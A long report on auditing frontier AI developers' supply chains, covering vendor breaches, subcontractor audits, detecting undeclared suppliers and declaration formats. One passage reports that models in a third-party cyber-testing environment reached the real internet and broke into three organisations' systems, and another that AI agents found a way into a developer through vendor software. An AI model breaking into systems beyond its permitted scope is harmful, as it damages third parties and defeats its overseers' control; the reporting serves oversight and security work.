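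Flow-down cannot work where there is no contract. In spring 2026, hackers planted password-stealing code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. Mercor, which used LiteLLM, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). LiteLLM's developers suspect that the attack reached them through Trivy, a free security scanner that hackers had already compromised (TechNadu, *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach*). For Anthropic, Mercor is a first-tier supplier, LiteLLM is second-tier and Trivy is third-tier. But open-source projects generally promise nothing to the people who download their software.

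An auditor can still ask Mercor what free software it runs, who approves updates and which passwords each program can read. LiteLLM's maintainers removed the malicious code within hours of its discovery, so a rule to wait a few days before installing new versions would probably have protected Mercor.

### What has gone wrong at vendors

The Mercor breach shows how little a customer may learn after an attack. A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages and videos of contractors. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about those claims. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the thieves had also obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

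Meta paused its work with Mercor. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes this. If the last allegation is true, a developer could have bought a rival's property without knowing it.

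Some failures are much simpler. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI kept thousands of pages of project documents for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. An auditor with a list of the links could have found this in an afternoon by opening them in a browser that wasn't logged in.

Testing firms can fail too. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees, is one of the few that specialize in testing how well models can hack, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all named Irregular after their models got out of its test environment and onto the public internet.

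Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Claude mostly took these systems for part of the exercise. The earliest of the six runs dated from April, but neither company noticed the break-ins until late July. Anthropic conceded that either firm could have read more of the transcripts or network logs, and promised stricter checks on its vendors.

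In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It came across the transcripts while assembling files for METR. Before relying on such a search, an auditor should get a full list of test runs from billing or server records and confirm that the search covered every run.

According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular said that the failure was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no open issues remained. Its spokesperson traced Meta's incident to the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* concludes that a customer should be able to learn months later whether a faulty set-up affected its own tests. That requires the tester to record which configuration it used for every run.

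Business software is easy to overlook because it has little to do with training. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's systems. Its researchers spent several days trying to break in directly, then deployed AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in third-party business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reported that the agents had reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

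Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that source code and model weights were untouched, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic has a bug-bounty programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and it accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both accounts appear in Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, which adds that Anthropic switched off the affected services until the vendors confirmed the repairs.

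The two sides disagree about how serious the entry was, but agree that it came through vendors. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who studied Cathedral's findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Cathedral has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells cybersecurity services to the US government.

### How other fields reach subcontractors

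A payroll company with hundreds of clients can't admit an auditor from each of them, so it usually hires one accounting firm to examine its controls and gives its clients the resulting service-organisation control (SOC) report. If the company relies on a subcontractor, the accountants can use the inclusive method, in which they also test the subcontractor's controls, and the subcontractor has to cooperate and sign its own statement. They can instead use the carve-out method, in which they leave the subcontractor out of the examination and list the controls that the payroll company assumes the subcontractor has.

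Carve-outs are much more common, partly because the subcontractor is often a large cloud host that publishes its own report. The reader then has to obtain that second report and check that it covers the same dates and the controls the first report assumes. If the second report carves out a third company, the reader needs that company's report too. A reader who stops early is relying on a clean report without having seen all the tests it depends on.

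Nobody seems to have measured how often SOC reports miss a serious weakness, but individual cases show their limits. Okta, which manages logins for thousands of companies, had SOC reports when the hacking group Lapsus$ got in through Sitel, a customer-support contractor, in January 2022. Okta ended its relationship with Sitel and decided to directly manage the devices that outside support staff use.

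AI developers already publicise SOC 2 reports, which cover security, and certificates for international security standards. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that these strengthen confidence in particular technical claims, but see little evidence that assurance extends to how a developer governs itself as a whole. A SOC 2 report on a data vendor would similarly cover passwords and backups, but probably not who wrote the answers in its data.

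The US defence department makes its contractors pass cybersecurity requirements on to their subcontractors. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a company that handles only basic contract information has to meet 15 requirements, and one that handles more sensitive unclassified information has to meet 110. The requirements depend on the information each company handles, so a third-tier machine shop that receives sensitive drawings has to meet all 110, even if a larger firm above it never sees the drawings. Contractors have to make sure a subcontractor has the required CMMC status before hiring it.

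The department began putting CMMC into new contracts in November 2025 and scheduled wider use of outside assessors for November 2026, so it is too early to know whether breaches will fall. The evidence that suppliers can't grade themselves is better. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104 points on a scale from −203 to 110, but a consultant it hired later put the score at −142. In 2025 the company paid $4.6 million to settle a case over its cybersecurity failures.

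AI developers could copy the rule that bases requirements on the information a firm handles. A firm whose staff grade answers about pathogens or can see an unreleased model would need an outside assessment, whatever its tier in the supply chain. A firm that only schedules job interviews could complete a questionnaire instead.

Companies that buy tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold have the longest supply chains. A phone maker may be six or seven contracts away from a mine in eastern Congo, so tracing every contract is impractical. But the metal from thousands of mines passes through a few hundred smelters and refiners on its way to thousands of manufacturers. Auditors therefore focus on where the smelters bought their ore, and manufacturers only need to find out which smelters supplied them.

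The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that 67% of the companies that had to investigate their minerals under the American disclosure rule in 2014 could not determine the country of origin. The audits also rely on tags attached to the sacks near the mine. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness accused the main tagging scheme, ITSCI, of laundering smuggled minerals, which ITSCI denied. In 2024 the GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and linked it to a spread of violence around small gold mines.

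So auditing smelters has made tracing much cheaper without achieving the law's purpose. Cheaper tracing is still attractive for AI, because Mercor connects tens of thousands of workers with at least five developers, and one good examination of Mercor could serve all of them. Data can also be easier to trace than metal, whose origin is lost in smelting. A vendor can put a worker's identification number on every answer and keep it attached, if the contract requires this before the work begins.

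### An audit of contracted work

1. Compile a contract register. The purchasing department's list may be incomplete, because at some labs individual researchers or teams sign their own data contracts, worth anything from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, according to The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*. OpenAI has a central data team, which makes the job easier. For each contract, the register should give the vendor, the work, project code names, the systems the vendor can enter, known subcontractors and the audit terms.

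2. Match the register to payments. The auditor takes the ledger, including company cards, and looks for payments without a contract and contracts without a payment. If the register lists 140 vendors and the ledger shows payments to 155, somebody has to explain the other 15. Free software and unpaid testing won't appear in the ledger, so the auditor also needs the list of outside accounts that can log in.

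3. Choose vendors by risk. Gomez and colleagues describe how internal auditors set their priorities by the organisation's risks instead of visiting each department in turn. The same method suits vendors, but spending is a poor measure of risk, as a 35-person testing firm has shown. Access to unreleased models, dangerous subject matter, past incidents and heavy subcontracting all matter more. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025) adds foreign ownership, which might give competitors access to valuable American data. An auditor with 155 vendors might examine the 15 riskiest and pick another 10 at random, so that no vendor can be sure of being left alone.

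4. Visit, in person or by video. Many data firms have no workshop to inspect, because their contractors work from home. It is more useful to pick one delivered batch and follow it backwards, from the developer's files to the vendor's quality checks, the worker's account and the payment. If the trail ends at another company's invoice, the auditor has found a subcontractor. An in-person visit makes more sense for a testing firm, where the auditor can try to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed machine.

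5. Interview workers, and compare what they say with the records.

6. Keep each finding open until someone has tested the repair. Every finding needs a named person responsible and a deadline. A vendor's email saying that it has fixed a flaw is a reason to test again. The auditor should also ask whether the same flaw affected earlier work, since the models in Irregular's faulty environment had produced results that developers may have relied on.

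### Talking to the workers

Interviews are the best way to learn things that vendors don't record or would prefer not to record. Workers know whether they pasted answers from a chatbot, whether a relative used their account, and whether a manager told them to skip the safety questions.

Contractors may not know whose model they worked on. Mercor has withheld this from contractors, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI to Do Human Jobs*. Some have also never heard of the company that supplied their work to the AI developer, because Scale AI and Surge AI have recruited through platforms with other names, such as Remotasks and DataAnnotation. The auditor should therefore bring project code names, dates and sample tasks, and ask about those.

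The auditor should choose which workers to interview from payment records, because a vendor asked to suggest workers will suggest satisfied ones. Workers need a written release from their confidentiality agreements, payment for their time and a promise that their names won't reach the vendor. If the vendor has monitoring software on workers' computers, as the lawsuits against Mercor allege, a phone call is safer than a video call on the same computer, which is unlikely to be private.

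Suppose 5% of a vendor's workers have seen a problem. Interviewing 59 randomly chosen workers gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only half of those who know about the problem are willing to say so, the auditor needs about 120 interviews for the same chance of hearing about it. That is feasible by phone, even for a vendor with 30,000 contractors. Five interviews that turn up nothing are only weak evidence that the problem is absent.

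Audit results also depend on who performs the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 factory audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, had less training, or were paid by the supplier instead of the buyer. Data work is a different industry, but the remedy is cheap. The developer, or several developers together, should pay for the audit and rotate the auditors periodically.

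### Vendors that serve rivals or refuse

A vendor with several competing clients has a good reason to limit what an auditor sees, because its project list would reveal what each client is trying to teach its next model. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because rival developers feared leaks. The mix of clients is also widening. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants more customers in Asia, including Chinese developers. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk puts Chinese labs at about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

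The simplest answer is a shared audit, in which one firm examines the controls that protect all clients, such as identity checks and the separation of projects, and every client receives the same report. Each client also gets a private annex about its own work. The auditor can test the separation by checking whether the account of a worker who has served two rivals could open both sets of files at once. Developers that organise the audit together should keep prices out of their discussions, or they may have trouble with competition law.

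A shared audit can also compare the payments clients declare with the contractor's revenue. About 91% of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026, or roughly $560 million, came from model makers. If the clients in the scheme declared payments of $400 million for that period, the auditor would know that the remaining $160 million or so came from other clients or undeclared contracts.

Some vendors will still refuse. The auditor should first find out what they object to. A vendor that won't hand over workers' names may accept interviews through an intermediary, and one that won't admit a rival's auditor may accept an accounting firm. A recent SOC report can cover some of the security questions.

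A developer has more power over a data vendor than over a cloud host. A vendor that earns 91% of its revenue from model makers can't easily ignore several of them at once, and Meta was able to pause its work with Mercor without shutting down a data centre. If nothing else works, the developer can move sensitive projects elsewhere first and the rest when contracts expire. But Slack and Okta have customers in every industry, so they will probably offer the developer the same standard report they give everyone else.

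Replacing the vendor doesn't recover evidence about data already in a trained model, so the auditor must still qualify the opinion. If 8% of the spending on contracted work went to firms that refused, the audit report should give that figure, name the firms if the contract allows, and describe the work they did. The gap is small if the firms only corrected grammar, but if their work included all the grading of dangerous biology answers, that may be reason enough to withhold an opinion on the model's safety training.

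## Finding suppliers and inputs that were not declared

An undeclared supplier is a bigger problem than a vendor that refuses access, because the auditor doesn't know to ask about it. The auditor has to find records that the developer didn't write and search them for names, payments and buildings missing from the declaration.

### Comparing the seller's records with the buyer's

Sellers keep records of their sales, so an auditor can use two-sided matching, which compares what sellers shipped with what the buyer says it received. For example, a developer declares that it received 40,000 chips last year, and its sellers report shipping it 43,500. When the auditor compares serial numbers, 39,800 chips are on both lists, 200 are only on the developer's and 3,700 are only on the sellers'. The 200 may have been shipped the previous December. The 3,700 matter more because, although they may still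 have been in transit at the end of the year, they may instead be in a building that isn't on the declaration.

If the auditor contacts only the sellers that the developer names, the developer can leave out any it wants to hide. The auditor should also write to sellers that the developer didn't name and ask whether they sold the developer anything. This is feasible for chips, since letters to a few dozen chip designers, server makers and cloud hosts would cover most of the market. Data vendors are too numerous for this approach, and a small one might not answer.

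The auditor also has to search suppliers' sales records for the names of the developer's subsidiaries, lessors and brokers. In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Broadcom's sales records will presumably name the new company, so a search for "Anthropic" would miss those chips.

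An auditor can also use two lists to estimate roughly how many suppliers are missing from both. Suppose bank records reveal 120 suppliers, a list of outside login accounts reveals 50, and 40 are on both. The bank records then include 40 of the 50 suppliers with logins, or 80%. If they include 80% of all suppliers, there are 150 in total. The auditor has seen 130 (120 + 50 − 40), so about 20 are still missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. But the estimate assumes that suppliers missing from one list are no more likely than others to be missing from the second. A developer hiding a supplier would keep it off both, so the method is better at estimating careless omissions than deliberate ones.

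### Syria's barite

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor. The following year the IAEA received information that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor, and began asking Syria about its purchases, including one of barite, a heavy mineral that builders add to concrete to block radiation.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. After the bombing, the atomic energy agency stopped the deliveries and never collected the remaining barite.

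Both uses are civilian, and neither would have been suspicious by itself, but the contradiction between them made the purchase worth investigating. The cancelled deliveries seem at least as suspicious, since hospitals would still have needed their treatment rooms after Israel bombed the building in the desert. Even so, the IAEA concluded only that it could not exclude a nuclear purpose. The buyer usually supplies the use given in shipping documents, so the documents suggested that Syria had given two explanations but did not show which, if either, was true.

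An auditor of AI inputs could make the same comparison. A developer might describe a vendor's work as "customer support examples" while the vendor's invoice is for 4,000 questions about virology. There may be a good explanation for the mismatch, but the auditor would know to ask about it.

### Electricity, satellite images and customs records

Power records can reveal extra chips at a site the auditor already knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, or about a kilowatt per chip. If a site with 10,000 declared H100s draws 13 megawatts, the extra 3 megawatts could be powering 3,000 undeclared chips, but ordinary servers or inefficient cooling during a hot month could also explain it. Cooling records provide a second measure of power use, because nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat. Normal readings don't rule out undeclared chips, since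 the utility's meter misses any power the site generates itself, and a site that leaves declared chips idle can run undeclared ones without drawing more than expected.

Satellite images can reveal undeclared data centres, which have distinctive cooling equipment. But they don't show who is renting a building, and a facility underground or inside a factory may not be recognisable. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, combined images with permits and company documents and identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. From the available information, it could trace 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The comparison supports the advice of Scher and Thiergart to track chips through the supply chain rather than hope to detect secret data centres, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or who is using it.

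Customs records list the importer, the seller, the value and a description of the goods, so they are a good source of information on imported chips, servers and cooling equipment. However, the standard tariff categories group AI servers with ordinary computers, and smugglers lie about what they are shipping. Much of the customs data that companies sell to researchers covers only sea freight, while expensive electronics often travel by air. Governments have fuller records, but an audit firm would need permission to see them.

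These sources are not much use for finding data or contracted work, which arrive over the internet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

### What Anthropic's share filing reveals

Payments can reveal every kind of supplier, including data vendors and staffing firms. The auditor should get statements directly from the developer's banks, because a dishonest developer can leave a payment out of its own ledger. Financial auditors also trace payments made after the end of the year back to what they were for. A $3 million payment in January might be for data that a vendor delivered in October and the developer never recorded.

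Bank statements can still be misleading. A developer can pay a supplier in shares or cloud credits, or an investor can pay on the developer's behalf. The description of a payment may also be false, so the auditor should ask whether it makes sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a big AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of computing power to simulate the weather.

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn from financial disclosure alone. It reveals that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on data centres through 2045. An earlier draft, described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), gave amounts for six suppliers:

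| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft commits a breach and fails to remedy it |
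| AMD | More than $20 billion | Supply of computing capacity |

The names and amounts in a prospectus are a good start for an auditor who wants to know which companies to write to. They are also more reliable than those in a press release, because lying to investors in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and prosecution.

The total value of the deals is harder to use. Reuters' figure in September was $518 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the total in its October public filing, and that MarketWatch added up the deals and estimated that they could be worth as much as $807 billion. These figures cover different periods and treat optional spending differently, so an auditor can't conclude that Anthropic found $377 billion worth of new suppliers between September and November.

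Spending is also a poor measure of how many chips a developer uses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters. That would rent about 570,000 chips at $3 an hour per chip, but only about 340,000 at $5. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's October filing gives neither its capacity in gigawatts nor the share of each type of chip.

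Suppliers' filings can fill some of these gaps. TeraWulf, which leases out data centres, disclosed a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. That gives the auditor a place to visit and a capacity to compare with the developer's declaration. But capefearadvisors also found that CoreWeave had announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release and had not mentioned it in any of its securities filings. The absence of a deal from a supplier's filings is therefore weak evidence that no deal exists.

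Small suppliers are the biggest gap. A company has to disclose what matters to investors, and a $50 million data contract is less than 0.01% of $895 billion. Shareholders would hardly care about a contract that size, but it would matter a great deal to a safety auditor if it paid for examples of how to break into power stations.

### Searching public sources

The IAEA's Open Source Information System automatically searches the web for terms related to nuclear technology and collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. According to Krawec, it adds new items twice a day and tags each with the country, facility and stage of the nuclear process it concerns. An AI model ranks the items by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item and correct its tags, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. They use the collection in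 the IAEA's annual reviews of states.

Krawec proposes a public version for AI that would include patents, research collaborations and shipments of computer hardware. An auditor looking for suppliers could add job advertisements, building permits, court filings and forums where data workers discuss their projects. Vendors often advertise their well-known customers, so a sales page may reveal a contract that the developer did not declare.

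Public sources are one of the few ways to find undeclared data vendors from outside. But ten articles may all repeat one mistaken report, so simply counting them can make a claim look well confirmed when it isn't. Companies also choose what to announce, and workers who know a project only by its code name may guess the customer wrongly. The auditor should trace each claim to its origin and treat it as a reason to ask for a record.

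### Asking the people who would know

The IAEA often learns about secret sites from national intelligence agencies. Private auditors have no intelligence service, but they can talk to staff, and large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many employees of suppliers.

The most useful people to interview may have ordinary jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions data centre operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who maintain heating and cooling. For data, the auditor could ask the engineer who loads new datasets where each folder came from, and ask the accounts clerk which invoices didn't fit the usual categories. It helps to interview people separately and ask them the same questions,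 because people who are lying may struggle to keep their stories consistent with each other. But honest employees forget things, repeat rumours and know only their own part of the project, so a contradiction between two of them doesn't mean either is lying.

In a whistleblower programme, unlike an interview, the employee decides to report something. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of the claims their employer makes to the verifier. This is especially useful for supplier lists, because an employee who has worked with a vendor for six months will immediately notice its absence, which an auditor could miss even after studying the list for days. Baker and colleagues also suggest anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular meetings in person, so that an employer can't easily cut its staff off from the verifier.

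Whistleblowing is more likely to expose an undeclared supplier when more employees know about it. If 50 employees know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 64%. With only five such employees, it falls to about 10%. A careful cheat would involve few people and choose loyal ones. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of staff a project needs, and therefore the number of possible whistleblowers.

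Whistleblower reports can be mistaken or malicious, and rewards may encourage weak ones. A lack of reports may mean only that people are afraid to make them. California's SB 53 protects mainly whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so the audit contract may need to protect a purchasing clerk.

### Why the checks must be independent

An auditor can combine several imperfect checks, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. If each of three independent checks has a 40% chance of finding an undeclared supplier, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so together they have about a 78% chance of finding it.

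But the auditor might have compared the supplier list with the company's ledger, a spending report, and a tax summary that the finance department prepared. If the report and the summary both come from the ledger, a supplier missing from the ledger will be missing from all three, and the chance of detection may stay near 40%.

Partly independent checks fall in between. Suppose half of the developers hiding a supplier falsify their ledgers, which defeats all three checks, and each check independently catches 80% of the other half. Each check then catches 40% overall, but the three together catch only about 50%.

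The auditor should ask who first recorded the information before counting a second source as confirmation. A bank statement, a supplier's delivery records and an interview with a technician can confirm one another because they have different origins, but five reports from the developer's finance software count as only one source.

### From a discrepancy to a finding

Independent checks also produce more false alarms. An auditor might have 200 possible suppliers to check, four of which really are undeclared suppliers. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 10% of the other 196, the auditor can expect to find three of the four and wrongly flag about 53 companies. Investigating only companies flagged by at least two checks reduces the false alarms to five or six, but it also lowers the chance of finding each undeclared supplier from 78% to 35%. It usually makes more sense to follow up every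 flag with a quick question and visit only the companies whose flags remain unexplained.

The IAEA's correspondence with Syria shows how an inquiry can stall. In July 2008 the IAEA asked Syria about its purchases, and it received an explanation in February 2009. In April it replied that Syria had answered only partially, and Syria's next letter came without the supporting documents the IAEA had requested, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009). The IAEA then asked for the hospital project's plans in June and October 2009. Almost a year later, the IAEA (2010) reported to its board that it was still waiting for them. An audit contract can prevent some of these delays by setting deadlines, such as ten working days to answer a question and another ten to produce the documents.

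The IAEA had more success with a second Syrian case. In 2008 and 2009, at a small research reactor in Damascus, inspectors found particles of processed uranium that did not match Syria's declared inventory. Syria first suggested that the particles came from laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the IAEA's samples didn't support this. Syria then admitted to unreported experiments with ore concentrate from a plant at Homs. In April 2011 it let inspectors take samples at the plant, and the results fitted the new explanation. The IAEA returned the matter to routine inspections.

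The IAEA's 2011 report gives each finding a strength that matches the evidence:

- The bombed building was "very likely" a reactor.
- The IAEA could not exclude a nuclear purpose for the barite.
- Syria's explanation of the uranium particles was "not inconsistent" with the IAEA's findings.
- The IAEA had too little information to assess three other sites that might have been related to the reactor.

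An AI auditor could use a similar scale for suppliers, from "confirmed undeclared" to "unable to assess". The report should also explain how the auditor resolved each false alarm. If the developer had entered a vendor under its old name, the auditor should correct the record and check whether other vendors have changed names. The auditor should not publish a supplier's name before the supplier has had a chance to reply, since a false accusation could drive away its customers.

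The findings about Syria became firmer only after Bashar al-Assad fell and a new government cooperated. In September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the bombed building had been a reactor under construction (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). It also confirmed that a connected site held about 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the metal, according to the Associated Press' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*.

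### When the developer refuses

Syria had refused for years to let inspectors visit the three other sites, saying they were military. Brundage and colleagues recommend responding to unjustified refusals with an adverse inference, which means concluding that someone who withholds evidence probably does so because it would hurt their case.

The main standards for financial audits are more cautious. ISA 705 is the international standard on when an auditor should depart from a clean opinion, and AS 3105 is its counterpart for companies listed in the United States. Both distinguish evidence that the accounts are wrong from a lack of evidence:

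| What the auditor has | If the problem is important but limited | If it could affect the accounts as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not reliable |
| Not enough evidence to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

A refusal by itself therefore leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, while an adverse opinion requires evidence that something is wrong. Under AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes significant restrictions on the audit. ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction, inform the board if it won't, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor should resign where that is practical and legal. ISA 505 comes closer to an adverse inference. If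 management won't let the auditor write to an outside party, the auditor has to ask why and reconsider the risk of fraud.

A refusal is stronger evidence that a developer is hiding a supplier when honest developers rarely refuse. In a hypothetical case, 5% of developers are hiding a supplier, and 80% of those would refuse a particular request. If 20% of honest developers would also refuse, perhaps because of a confidentiality clause, only about 17% of those that refuse are hiding something. The auditor could instead offer to read the records on site and report only whether the supplier's name appears. If just 2% of honest developers refuse that offer, and 80% of those hiding a supplier still do, about 68% of those that refuse are hiding something. The auditor should therefore offer a way to protect secrets before drawing any inference from a refusal. The IAEA made Syria a similar offer, which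 makes Syria's refusal harder to explain innocently.

Baker and colleagues also mention the option of defining a refusal as a violation of the procedure. A contract could do this for records the developer controls, but not for a supplier's records. The auditor could then report a breach without claiming to know what the developer was hiding.

### Can an auditor ever be confident that nothing is missing?

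Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about detecting large amounts of undeclared computing power. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, of which three rely on hardware in or around the chips and three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could provide meaningful evidence of compliance, and they found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified. A cheat who defeats one layer may be exposed by another. For example, someone who builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that have done such work, and its employees could report the project.

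That optimism depends on further research into the hardware layers, and their list of evasions can't include those that nobody has thought of yet.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better technology may not settle the matter. A developer or government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves some uncertainty about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better analysis speeds up this cycle because it extracts more secrets from the same records, giving the monitored side a reason to share even less.

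His example comes from the debate over banning nuclear tests. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a big enough cavity, but this requires suitable geology, a lot of digging and a way to hide the other signs of a test. Opponents of a ban stressed that it could be done, while supporters stressed how difficult it was. As with the number of inspections, the science couldn't settle how much risk was acceptable. Daley concludes, "We will not prove the negative." He proposes instead that the parties test possible evasions, state the remaining uncertainty and base demands for more access on the results.

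The IAEA accepted long ago that it could not prove absolutely that a state was complying and would have to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. Baker and colleagues don't promise absolute proof either. The disagreement is over whether governments would accept the remaining uncertainty once the technology worked. Daley's worry seems well founded for the United States and China, which both have powerful opponents of any deal and good reasons to fear spies. It is less serious for a commercial audit, because the parties can agree at the start on how much certainty is enough. The contract might require a 90% chance of finding an undeclared purchase of 3,200 chips within three months, and let the auditor ask for more access only after showing that a particular evasion would work.

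Such a target is much harder to set for a small dataset, which may fall outside Baker and colleagues' six layers and involve only three people. An auditor can search bank records and show the supplier list to staff, but nobody has measured how often those checks would find a deliberately hidden dataset.

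## What a supply-chain declaration would have to contain

An auditor looking for a hidden supplier needs a declaration specific enough for evidence to contradict. If a developer has named six cloud providers, an invoice from a seventh contradicts the declaration and counts as a finding. The same invoice would not contradict a declaration of "computing capacity from several leading cloud providers".

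A supply-chain declaration should therefore consist mostly of entries that somebody else's records could prove wrong. No existing form does this for chips, data and contracted work together, but several are worth borrowing from.

### Existing forms

Krawec proposes a "hardware inventory report", modelled on the list of nuclear material that the IAEA receives for each plant. That list gives the type, quantity, location and physical form of the material, and any changes since the last report. For AI, the developer or the operator of the data centre would list everything in the building, from chips and memory to network equipment and cooling, and send the list in confidence to a central authority. Letting the operator file is sensible, since a developer that rents chips may not know their serial numbers. Auditors would have little use for a list of circuit boards, but the cooling entries would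 help them because cooling limits how many chips the building can run. The proposal has no entry for who owns the chips or who rents them.

MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a more exact chip register. Each government would list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The connections matter because a thousand chips on a fast network can train one model together much more easily than the same chips spread over a hundred offices.

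For data, the closest existing document to a supply-chain declaration is a bill of materials, a list of a product's parts. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea from manufacturing to its adoption by programmers. Most software lists now use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the security group OWASP. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners revised their guidance on what these lists should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) calls for a fingerprint of each component and a digital signature. It also asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. However, authors may leave out files that aren't code, so a training dataset might not appear.

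The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) tried to fill that gap in May with fifty fields for AI systems, ten of them about datasets. The dataset fields cover where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, its licence, its fingerprint and, for synthetic data, the method that produced it. The guidance is voluntary and weak on chips. Its only hardware field links to an existing list of the hardware the system is deployed on, so a developer could fill it in correctly without mentioning the chips that trained the model.

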